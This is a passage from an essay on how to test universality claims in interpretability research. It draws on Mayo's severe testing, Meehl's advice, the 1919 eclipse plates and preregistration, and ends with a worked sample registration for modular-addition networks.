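| All have M | 0.38 | practically 0 |
| More than 90% have M | 0.998 | practically 0 |
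| More than half have M | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |
| At least one has M | 1 | 1 |

A claim that all networks contain M is the easiest kind to refute, but it can never pass a severe test, because the results would look almost the same if one network in a thousand lacked M. Failing to find M in one network does not refute the claim unless researchers can confirm by another method that M is absent.

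For a claim about most networks, only the share of counterexamples matters, and estimating it requires a fair sample of the networks the claim covers. A hundred runs of one training program are a fair sample of what that program produces, but Trott points out that published language models are not a fair sample of possible ones, because their developers built them for particular research or commercial purposes. If 70 of 100 published models had M, this would not show that most language models do.

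One correct positive is enough to establish that some network has M, however many other networks test negative. The danger is therefore false positives. If the detector gives a positive result for 1% of networks without M, a search of 100 such networks has a 63% chance of producing at least one false positive.

### The discarded eclipse plates

Researchers sometimes have good reason to throw out contrary data. Mayo (1996) discusses an example from a test of Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicted that the sun would bend light grazing its edge by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Newton's law predicted 0.87 arcseconds if light has mass. In May 1919, British astronomers photographed stars near the sun during a total eclipse, from Sobral in Brazil and from the island of Príncipe, and compared the stars' positions with those in photographs taken at night.

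One telescope at Sobral gave a deflection of 1.98 ± 0.18, and the one on Príncipe gave 1.61 ± 0.45. A second telescope at Sobral gave 0.93, according to North Coast Journal's *Einstein, Newton and the Eclipse of 1919*. The astronomers discarded this result, which was close to Newton's value, saying that the sun's heat had distorted the telescope's mirror.

Discarding these measurements looks like an ad hoc rescue. The philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that they seemed about as good as the ones the astronomers kept. According to Physics Today's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*, people now sometimes cite the episode as a prime example of experimenters fitting their data to the result they expected.

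Mayo defends the astronomers. They had recorded the fault before measuring anything, at three in the morning on the day after the eclipse, when they developed the first plates and saw that the stars were out of focus. A change of focus also changes the scale of the picture, which shifts the stars on the plate. The shift they were looking for was only about 0.015 millimetres, so even a small change of scale could imitate or hide it. To separate the two effects, they had to know the change of focus to within 0.03 millimetres, and for these plates they did not.

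The astronomers applied the same check to the other Sobral telescope, and it passed: stars looked alike on its eclipse plates and its comparison plates. The check could have found the suspect telescope sound or the good one faulty. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Tests and Scientific Inference*, adds that the astronomers only had to show that nobody could calculate a usable margin of error from the bad plates, not that those plates supported Einstein.

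In 1979, astronomers measured the discarded plates again with modern equipment and got 1.55 ± 0.34, which fits Einstein's prediction. This is reassuring, but the focus check had already justified the decision in 1919.

Newton's defenders tried to explain the deflection of starlight in other ways, but their explanations failed when tested. Hugh Newall suggested that gas in the sun's corona had bent the light, but enough gas to do this would have made the corona far brighter than it is and burned up passing comets. Oliver Lodge had announced in advance that he would find a Newtonian explanation if the result favoured Einstein. He then proposed changes in the ether, the substance that many physicists thought carried light, but he needed one value of a constant to explain the deflection and another to explain Mercury's orbit. Mayo objects to these hypotheses because they could not survive a severe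 test, not because they were designed to save Newton.

### Blaming the detector

Paulo and Belrose's comparison of two SAEs trained on one language model served the same purpose as the focus check. If the two dictionaries had matched almost perfectly, a defender of universality could not have blamed the SAEs for mismatches between separately trained models, and those mismatches would have counted heavily against universality. The dictionaries matched poorly, so a defender can fairly blame the SAEs for much of the mismatch between models.

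McCann's failed ablation tests are harder to explain away, unless the search paired the wrong attention heads. To test this, someone could run the search on a network and a rotated copy of it, where the right pairing is known. If the search found the right pairs, a defender of the hypothesis would need another explanation for the failed ablation tests.

Sometimes the best way to test a counterexample is to repeat the study with a better measurement. Mayo's example is a 1979 study that reported more cancer near power lines, although physicists had good reason to think the lines' magnetic fields were too weak to cause it. The study used the type of wiring at each home as a stand-in for the strength of the fields. When later researchers measured the fields themselves, they found no association with cancer. Interpretability researchers often use stand-ins too, such as using where a head attends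 to judge what it contributes to the output, so a counterexample found this way is worth checking with an intervention.

An excuse for a counterexample can also cast doubt on the results that support the hypothesis. Paul Meehl warned against "gerrymandering" auxiliary assumptions, which means invoking a complication where a theory failed and ignoring it where the theory succeeded. If a defender explains away a counterexample by saying that an SAE misses features in large models, they also have to explain why its successful matches in large models are reliable.

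### When a theory has earned a defence

These tests take work, and a defender whose excuse fails can always propose another. In *Appraising and Amending Theories*, Meehl (1990) argues that a theory should already have "money in the bank" to justify the effort, meaning that it has correctly predicted things that would be "a damn strange coincidence" if it were false. A theory gains almost no support from correctly predicting rain in April. It gains a lot from correctly naming the five rainy days, and more from also giving the rainfall on each day.

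Meehl suggests judging a prediction by how much of the possible range it allows and how far it misses. Suppose a quantity can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. One theory predicts a positive value, which allows half the range. Another predicts between 0.1 and 0.3, which allows a tenth. If the result is 0.4, the first theory succeeds and the second fails, but the second misses by only 5% of the range. Meehl would take the second more seriously. So if a precise universality claim narrowly misses, that may be better evidence that researchers are on the right track than if the claim that two networks are "more similar than chance" succeeds.

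The account of modular addition by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues has earned some credibility because it correctly predicted the flat disc. That is a reason to be patient if the next network doesn't quite fit. But this success doesn't support their looser definition of universality, which has not yet produced a risky prediction. The broad idea of universality has the same problem, since most of the risky predictions that came true came from much narrower theories.

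Meehl did not think anyone had clear rules for choosing which assumption to blame first, and offered only "friendly advice". A theory's track record can justify checking the detector for faults, but it is not evidence that the detector is faulty. In 1919, Newton's theory had the best track record of any scientific theory, and attempts to explain away the evidence against it still failed.

### Changing what counts as the same

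Any two networks that do the same task are alike if described abstractly enough. For example, two networks that add correctly both "turn pairs of numbers into their sums". A defender of universality could therefore answer every counterexample with a more abstract description, and universality would always be true. A critic can instead describe networks in so much detail that no two ever match. If whether two networks match depends on the description, it is unclear whether universality is a claim about the networks at all.

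One reply is that a definition of sameness is worth using only if it can count some networks as different. Researchers can check this on networks that they know work differently. Suppose they build 20 pairs, each made of two networks with different mechanisms, and the definition counts the networks in every pair as the same. It would then count almost any two networks as the same, so a match under it is no evidence. If it correctly separates 19 of the pairs, a match is some evidence that two networks share a mechanism. The method that Bayat Makou and colleagues used to compare circuits passed a check of this kind in all six networks they built for it. The idea that all modular-addition networks carry out the same map from a torus to a circle could not pass such a check.

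A useful definition also lets researchers predict something about one network from what they know about another. If they know only that two networks both add correctly, they can predict the second network's answers but nothing about its internals. If they know that both represent numbers on circles with the same few frequencies, they can predict which ablations will damage the second network. More abstract definitions cover more networks but usually predict less about each one, so the lost predictions measure what a defender gives up by retreating to a more abstract definition.

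This also gives researchers a way to choose a level of description. Vilas and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers often choose it arbitrarily, for instance by copying earlier studies. They contrast this with research on speech recognition, where theories had long held that the brain must divide the stream of sound into segments. Neuroscientists made progress on how it does so by studying the rhythmic activity of whole groups of neurons instead of the wiring between them. That level was a good choice because its parts corresponded to the operations in the theory. Trott hopes that interpretability will eventually have a classification of models that predicts which pairs share which mechanisms. A definition of sameness that supported such predictions would be worth using.

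The objection is still partly right. Several levels of description can pass both tests, and two networks may be the same at one level and different at another, so there is no single true answer to whether networks are "universal". The objection defeats universality claims that don't specify a level, but not claims that specify one before the comparison. A defender who tries ten definitions and reports the one that fits has the same problem as a researcher who looks for 20 mechanisms and reports the best, and needs to test that definition on new networks.

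### The same standard for confirmations

The eclipse astronomers also looked for faults behind the result that favoured Einstein. Arthur Eddington, who led the Príncipe expedition, worried that the telescope might have shifted the stars' apparent positions. The astronomers photographed a different group of stars at the same height in the sky, without the sun nearby. Those stars should also have shifted if the telescope was responsible, but they had not. In interpretability, running a detector on networks that lack M similarly checks whether the detector itself produces the positive result.

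Under the same standard, positive and negative results can deserve different weight. Meehl complained in 1978 that a researcher who welcomes a successful prediction but keeps the theory after a failed one is playing "heads I win, tails you lose". Mayo (2015), in *Heads I win, tails you lose?*, replies that this can be reasonable. With the telescopes of 1919, astronomers could easily have missed the deflection of starlight even if it was real, so failing to find it would have been weak evidence against Einstein's theory. Once better instruments existed, the same failure would have been strong evidence against it.

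A detector's two error rates determine how much each result counts:

| Detector | A positive is | A negative is |
|---|---|---|
| Finds M in 40% of networks with it, fires on 1% of those without | 40 times as likely if M is present | 1.65 times as likely if M is absent |
| Finds M in every network with it, fires on half of those without | twice as likely if M is present | possible only if M is absent |

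A researcher can fairly report the first detector's positives and discount its negatives, and do the reverse with the second. But a researcher can't fairly treat a detector as reliable when it finds M and unreliable when it doesn't, without having measured either error rate.

Meehl's "crud factor" is another reason to be strict with confirmations. He observed that in psychology almost everything correlates with everything else to some extent. When he and David Lykken tested every pair of variables in a large dataset, 92% were significantly related. Researchers with many unrelated theories could each have cited some of those correlations as support. Networks trained on the same text are likely to have a crud factor too, since they share the statistics of that text whatever circuits they use. A universality claim has to predict more similarity than the shared text would produce, or similarity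 of a particular kind.

### Would the rules kill good young theories?

Lakatos summed up Popper's recipe for science as boldness in conjectures and "austerity in refutations". A critic could say that the four rules are too austere, because new theories nearly always face counterexamples and nobody has had time to test the excuses for them. Meehl's advice seems to make this worse, since a new theory has no record of successful predictions.

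But young theories usually have poor instruments, and weighing counterexamples by the quality of the instrument protects these theories. Networks trained on modular multiplication, for example, seemed to use nearly every frequency until someone listed the numbers in a different order. If researchers had first tried the original analysis on a network built to use a few frequencies in the new order, they would have learned that the analysis could not find those frequencies, and the apparent counterexample would have counted for very little.

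The rules also distinguish a theory that has failed tests from one that has hardly faced any. Mayo points out that Einstein's theory of gravity was hardly tested for about four decades after 1919. Physicists had few ways to connect it with experiments, but this did not count against it. In the 1960s they began building rival theories, partly to avoid accepting Einstein's too soon. One rival implied that the earth and the moon fall at different rates. Physicists timed signals sent to the moon and back and detected no difference, using instruments sensitive enough for this to be good evidence for Einstein's theory.

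These replies do not protect every true theory. The chemists who defended Prout's theory tested their excuse, but many anomalies remained, and nobody could yet test the hidden assumption that was at fault. Under the rules, the anomalies would have counted against the theory for decades, and that verdict would have been wrong, though fair on the evidence. Like Lakatos's standards, however, the rules would have let chemists keep working on it.

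Unlike those chemists, interpretability researchers can build small networks with known mechanisms and test their assumptions directly. This is much harder with large language models, so for now a failed search in a large model should usually count for less than one in a small network.

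## How a universality test could be preregistered

To preregister a study, researchers make a timestamped record of its hypotheses, measures, thresholds and planned analysis before they see the data. Readers can then compare the plan with the published paper. This matters for severity because ten matches out of ten are weaker evidence if the researchers would have loosened the definition of a match after getting only seven.

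In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan before anyone collects data, and promises to publish the results however they turn out. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

### Results in other fields

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 of them found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 published later were registered, and only 2 found such a benefit. Twelve of those 25 found a benefit on some other heart-related measure, so without a declared main outcome, researchers could have presented almost half of them as successes. Reporting standards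 also became stricter around 2000, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

The evidence from psychology on preregistration is mixed. *Preregistration in practice* cites an earlier comparison in which 44% of registered reports had positive results, against 96% of ordinary papers. But its own comparison found that preregistered studies had no lower share of positive results than ordinary ones. One possible reason is that many plans are too vague to constrain researchers. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, cites a finding that about half of preregistered psychology experiments did not report all the hypotheses they had registered.

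### Attempts in machine learning

After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, researchers organised a workshop at NeurIPS 2020 for papers without results. Authors described an experiment and why they expected it to work, and ran it only after reviewers had accepted the paper. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment* says the motive was that reviewers reward beating the best score on a benchmark, so researchers leave out negative results and other groups unknowingly repeat the same experiments. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists 23 papers, none with a title about interpretability. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues repeated the workshop in 2021 with a full review cycle, as described in *The pre-registration workshop*.

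In the same year, van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed preregistration for research on natural language processing (NLP). In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) replied with a dialogue between two invented philosophers and concluded that the field should require preregistration only for studies that test a hypothesis in areas where a false positive could do serious harm, such as medicine or law.

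Some researchers argue that a negative result takes much more work than a positive one, because a single setting is enough to show that a technique helps, while showing that it doesn't help means trying every setting. This argument doesn't apply to universality, which is a claim about most networks, so a fair sample with too many failures refutes it.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) presents a two-stage form for studies that predict an outcome from data. Researchers define the problem and the measure of success before training any model. After training, but before looking at the test data, they record the final model and any changes to the plan. Six doctoral students tried the form on the task of predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. One came to prefer a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the registered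 one. When asked what they would do about a disappointing test result, three described going back to the test data, which would have made their final accuracy unreliable.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, makes a similar proposal for experiments in which language models replace human participants. To show why preregistration is needed, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned earlier. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed the human bias and presented their agreement as a sign of robustness. On Vaccaro's form, researchers therefore state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. If they plan to test several variants, they must list them all in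 advance and report every result.

### Looking before registering

Doctors can register a drug trial before any results exist, but anyone with a copy of a trained network can privately examine it as often as they like before registering a prediction, usually with little effort. Søgaard and colleagues illustrate the problem with Hippocrates, who could examine ten soldiers with brain injuries, register only the hypothesis that seemed to hold, and then test it on the same soldiers. Similarly, someone who had already seen curve neurons in AlexNet could register the prediction that AlexNet has them, but the test would have no severity because the prediction could not fail.

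The forms by Vaccaro and by Hofman and colleagues both include a statement that the researchers haven't yet collected or used the test data. The accuracy of that statement depends on the researchers' honesty and memory. It is safer to test networks that nobody could have inspected.

For small networks, researchers can train new seeds after registering, which gives them new data for each study. This avoids the problem raised by Søgaard and colleagues' sceptic, that a dataset can support only one honest preregistered study. The seeds have to be unpredictable, because a researcher can often repeat a training run exactly from its seed, and someone who registers seeds 1 to 14 could have already trained those networks. If 80% of networks learn a mechanism, a researcher who privately tries 50 batches of 14 seeds has an 89% chance of finding at least one batch in which every network learns it. To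 prevent this, researchers can commit in the plan to taking the seeds from a public random number that doesn't exist yet, such as the result of next week's lottery.

Few laboratories could afford to train a hundred large language models to settle a question about circuits. Instead, a third party could keep some models secret until researchers have registered their predictions and handed over the detector's code. Hofman and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in prediction contests, where the organisers publish the training data but withhold the answers to the test examples. The third party could also include unlabelled networks with known mechanisms to measure the detector's error rates. But this wouldn't help with GPT-2, which researchers have examined for years, and a handful of secret models is too few to severely test a claim about most models.

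Unlike either of these arrangements, adversarial collaboration can stop a researcher from choosing a convenient definition of sameness, because researchers who disagree design the test together and agree beforehand on what each result would show. For example, supporters and critics of a universal algorithm for modular addition would have to decide whether a projection of a torus counts as a match before they trained the next network. This takes time and goodwill. Either side could still look at existing networks in private, so the method works best with newly trained ones.

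### A registered study of explanation scores

Chen (2026) preregistered many of the analyses in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, a study of automated interpretability scores, which researchers use to compare sparse autoencoders. In one kind of test, a language model called the scorer reads an explanation of a feature, such as "words for relatives", and judges whether the marked tokens in a set of short passages fit it. The feature was active in the positive passages and inactive in the negative ones, where the software marks tokens at random.

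Chen found that a rule can score well just by counting the marks. In stored data for GPT-2 small, the software had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in each negative passage and 1.9 in each positive one. Chen's rule used the number of marks in the negatives and classified any passage with a different number as positive. Over 1,001 scoring runs, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on positives and negatives, so guessing gives 0.5.) Because the rule doesn't use the explanation, it would score just as well if the explanation were nonsense.

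The scorers didn't necessarily take the shortcut. When Chen changed the marks so that counting them was useless, the score of a Llama model that had produced many of the stored results changed by only 0.001. In a separate test, another model predicted how active a feature would be on each token of passages that gave no clue to where the activity would peak. Its predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.331 on average when it read the right explanation, and at 0.013 when it read another feature's. So a high score by itself is weak evidence for an explanation, but it becomes much better evidence if it is well above the scores of both the best shortcut and a shuffled explanation.

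The study also shows how exploration can lead to a registered test. After seeing the data, Chen looked for a rule that didn't require knowing how many marks the negatives had. Answering "yes" to any passage with fewer marks than the highest number in the run scored 0.905. Since Chen had chosen this rule because it did well, the figure might have been too high. Chen therefore registered the rule, then applied it to 500 features that had played no part in the choice. It scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language-model scorers. The 27 runs from a different model, Gemma, were too few to show whether the rule beat the scorers.

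Another registered test checked whether features rank differently because of where the activity peaks in a passage. Chen would conclude that the rankings had been harmed if they followed the position of the peaks more closely than they followed the rankings on clean passages. They didn't, so by the registered rule harm was "not shown". Chen then planted an artificial cue in half the features to check the test's sensitivity. The test detected harm in none of 200 trials, but the cue had barely changed the ranking, so the test's sensitivity is still unknown. Taking its negative result as proof that the rankings are sound would therefore repeat Ms. Rosy's mistake.

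Chen marked the analyses chosen after seeing the data, and added the results of the registered analyses without editing the rules. The paper also reports departures from the plan. In a trial run, one model failed on 21 of 100 sequences under the planned settings, so Chen changed the settings before the full run. Chen also never ran a planned comparison with a current language model. This record is much more informative than McCann's preset thresholds, one of which McCann kept after a change of method had made it almost certain to be met. But Chen will release the registration file only when the paper is published, so readers can't yet compare the plan with the paper.

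### How many seeds

Suppose the claim is again that more than 80% of seeds learn some mechanism, and the plan requires every network tested to pass. With a perfect detector, ten networks gave a severity of 0.89, and reaching 0.95 requires 14. If the detector also fires on half of the networks that lack the mechanism, reaching 0.95 requires 29.

A plan that allows no failures needs fewer seeds, but it rejects many true claims. The table gives the number of seeds needed for a severity of 0.95 when the plan allows a few failures. The last column shows how often the claim would pass if 95% of seeds learned the mechanism.

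| Failures allowed | Seeds, perfect detector | Seeds, detector that fires on half of networks without the mechanism | Chance of passing with a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 29 | 49% |
| 1 | 22 | 46 | 70% |
| 2 | 30 | 61 | 81% |

### A sample registration

The flat disc in modular-addition networks is a good candidate for a registered test. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found it in two published transformers, but they pooled the neurons from their own networks, so their results don't show what share of seeds produce a disc. These networks are small enough that a test could train hundreds of them.

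The disc also has an exact definition, because it requires each neuron's two phases, φ and ψ, to be equal. The two coordinates of the midpoint between the numbers explain this fraction of the variance in a simple neuron's input:

(1 + cos(φ − ψ))/2.

The fraction is 100% if the phases are equal and averages 50% if they are unrelated, as they can be on a torus. The midpoint would explain nothing for a neuron that received the Clock's combined angle. A threshold of 95% lets the phases differ by up to 26 degrees.

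A registration could then read as follows. The results of the detector test and the list of earlier looks are invented.

**Stage A: before testing the detector**

1. **Claim.** More than 80% of seeds produce a disc network.
2. **Population.** One-layer transformers with ordinary attention, trained to add modulo 59 with the attached program, that reach 99% accuracy on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. Networks that don't represent numbers on circles stay in the sample.
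3. **Sameness.** A neuron is a disc neuron if the midpoint's coordinates on a single circle explain at least 95% of the variance in its input. A network is a disc network if at least 90% of the neurons that ever fire are disc neurons, and if its accuracy stays above 95% when we replace each neuron's input with the value the midpoint formula gives.
4. **Earlier looks.** We have examined the two published networks and ten of our own, and tried thresholds of 90%, 95% and 99%.

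**Stage B: after testing the detector, before training the new networks**

5. **Error rates.** We built 120 networks in which one attention head reads the first number and another reads the second, fixed the phases and trained the remaining weights. The detector reported a disc in all 60 networks with equal phases and in none of the 60 with unequal phases. Some of the unequal phases were only 40 degrees apart, because easy cases alone would make the detector look too good.
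6. **Null baselines.** We will count disc neurons in 100 untrained networks and in 100 networks trained to memorise a table of random answers. If more than five networks in either group have at least 90% disc neurons, the disc is not specific to learning addition, and we will stop.
7. **Seeds and threshold.** We will train 100 networks, with seeds generated from the first national lottery draw after the date of this registration. The claim passes if at least 88 are disc networks.
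8. **Permitted excuses.** If a computer crashes, we will rerun the same seed. We will replace networks that miss the accuracy target and report how many did. If we find a fault in the detector, we will correct it, repeat the test in item 5 and reanalyse all 100 networks. Nothing else removes a network from the count.
9. **Interpretation.**

| Disc networks out of 100 | What we will conclude |
|---|---|
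| 88 or more | More than 80% of seeds in this population produce a disc |
| 69 to 87 | The test does not decide |
| 68 or fewer | The claim is false |

No result will tell us about other architectures, or about whether the networks process the disc in the same way afterwards.

The thresholds allow for errors the detector test could have missed. A detector that fires on 5% of networks without a disc would make no mistakes on 60 of them only 4.6% of the time, so its true false-positive rate is probably lower. If that rate were 5% and exactly 80% of seeds produced a disc, the detector would fire on 81% of networks, and 88 or more positives would occur 4.3% of the time. If the detector missed 5% of discs instead, it would fire on 76% of networks, and 68 or fewer positives would occur 4.3% of the time. Either conclusion therefore has a severity of about 0.96. If 95% of seeds produce a disc, the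 claim passes at least 83% of the time.

These figures depend on the 120 built networks being about as hard to classify as the new ones. A critic who thinks the built networks are too easy should say so before stage B.

The claim could well fail, since most of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained lacked circular embeddings by their strict measure, although the networks differed in settings as well as seeds. If the test gave a similar result, a defender could not exclude the networks without circular embeddings under item 2.

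### Room for exploration

Many studies start without a hypothesis, from a wish to understand a model. Søgaard and colleagues describe a sceptic who fears that preregistration would push researchers towards safe, predictable questions, and there is good reason for this fear in interpretability. Stander and colleagues found their coset circuits after noticing that one neuron's inputs clustered around a few values, which they could not have planned to look for. They might never have found this pattern if they had needed a journal's approval before examining the network.

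Researchers don't need to register exploratory work. They have to explore a few networks to find a mechanism they can make a claim about, and the registered test begins when they extend that claim to networks nobody has examined. As Vaccaro points out, a surprising result gains credibility if the researchers label it as exploratory and later confirm it in a registered study. With small networks, the confirmation may take only days.

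Some evidence also suggests that registration doesn't make research dull. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers assessed 29 registered reports and 57 comparable ordinary papers in psychology and neuroscience. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and no less novel or creative. The registered reports came from researchers who chose the format, so the study doesn't show what would happen if every journal required it.

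### Ways of gaming a registration

Researchers can also register a plan and then ignore it. Claesen and colleagues reviewed 27 preregistered psychology studies, according to a post on PLOS's blog *Absolutely Maybe*. Fourteen reported analyses that were not in the plan, and only three of those disclosed this. A registration is therefore useful only if reviewers compare it with the paper. For network experiments, a program could do part of this comparison by running the registered code on the new seeds and publishing the count.

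Maziarz raises a subtler problem, which would remain even if researchers followed their plans exactly. Results often depend on small design choices, and journals favor findings that differ from earlier ones. Researchers can therefore register whichever design is likely to give a new result, which Maziarz calls "pre-hacking". In a universality study, they might try ten definitions of sameness in private and register the one on which networks agree. Tests on networks trained from new seeds would then confirm the claim, and it would be true under that definition, but readers would be misled if they took it as evidence that networks are alike in general.

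The list of earlier looks in the sample registration partly addresses this, since readers can see how many definitions the researchers tried. The researchers could also register several definitions, including one chosen by a critic, and report the result for each. A dishonest researcher can still leave out the failures, but only by lying in a signed and dated document.

### Estimates and predictions

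Vaccaro argues that a plan can commit researchers to reporting an estimate with its margin of error, or a measure of predictive accuracy, as easily as a verdict such as "significant" or "not significant". Registration can therefore also suit researchers who would prefer to estimate quantities or compare predictions. In the sample test, 92 disc networks out of 100 would support the stronger claim that more than 85% of seeds produce a disc, with a severity of at least 0.95. The researchers could register that they will report the highest share they can support with that severity, without setting a pass mark. Bayesians could register their prior probabilities, which would prevent them from choosing convenient ones after seeing the result.

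### Whether usefulness is enough

Engineers who use a method to find and fix a fault in a single model have little reason to care whether another seed would have learned the same circuit. They can check whether the fault is gone, and that check doesn't depend on any universality claim.

The argument is weaker when people want to use the finding elsewhere. A monitor that reads a particular feature in one model may fail in the next, however well it worked on the first. To say that the feature recurs in the next model is to make a universality claim, and someone has to test it. Engineers could test each new model separately, but people hoped universality would make it unnecessary to start again each time.

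Researchers have as much freedom in choosing how to measure usefulness as they do with any other outcome. Hofman and colleagues give an example from earlier work on predicting how far social media posts spread. A model that predicted whether a post would be shared at least ten times was close to 100% accurate, mainly because few posts are shared that often. With the same data, a model that predicted the number of shares explained about 35% of the variance. A researcher who had tried both could have reported only the first and called the method a success. A claim that an interpretability method is useful therefore also needs a measure chosen in advance and a simple baseline to beat.

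Søgaard and colleagues advise preregistering studies where mistakes would have serious consequences, which seems sensible here too. A claim about curve neurons can be wrong for a few years without much harm, but a mistake is more serious if a company decides which models to test based on a claim that every model in a family uses the same mechanism to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers would also need somewhere to register such studies. The forum post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes a public database linked to a journal that would guarantee publication whatever the result.
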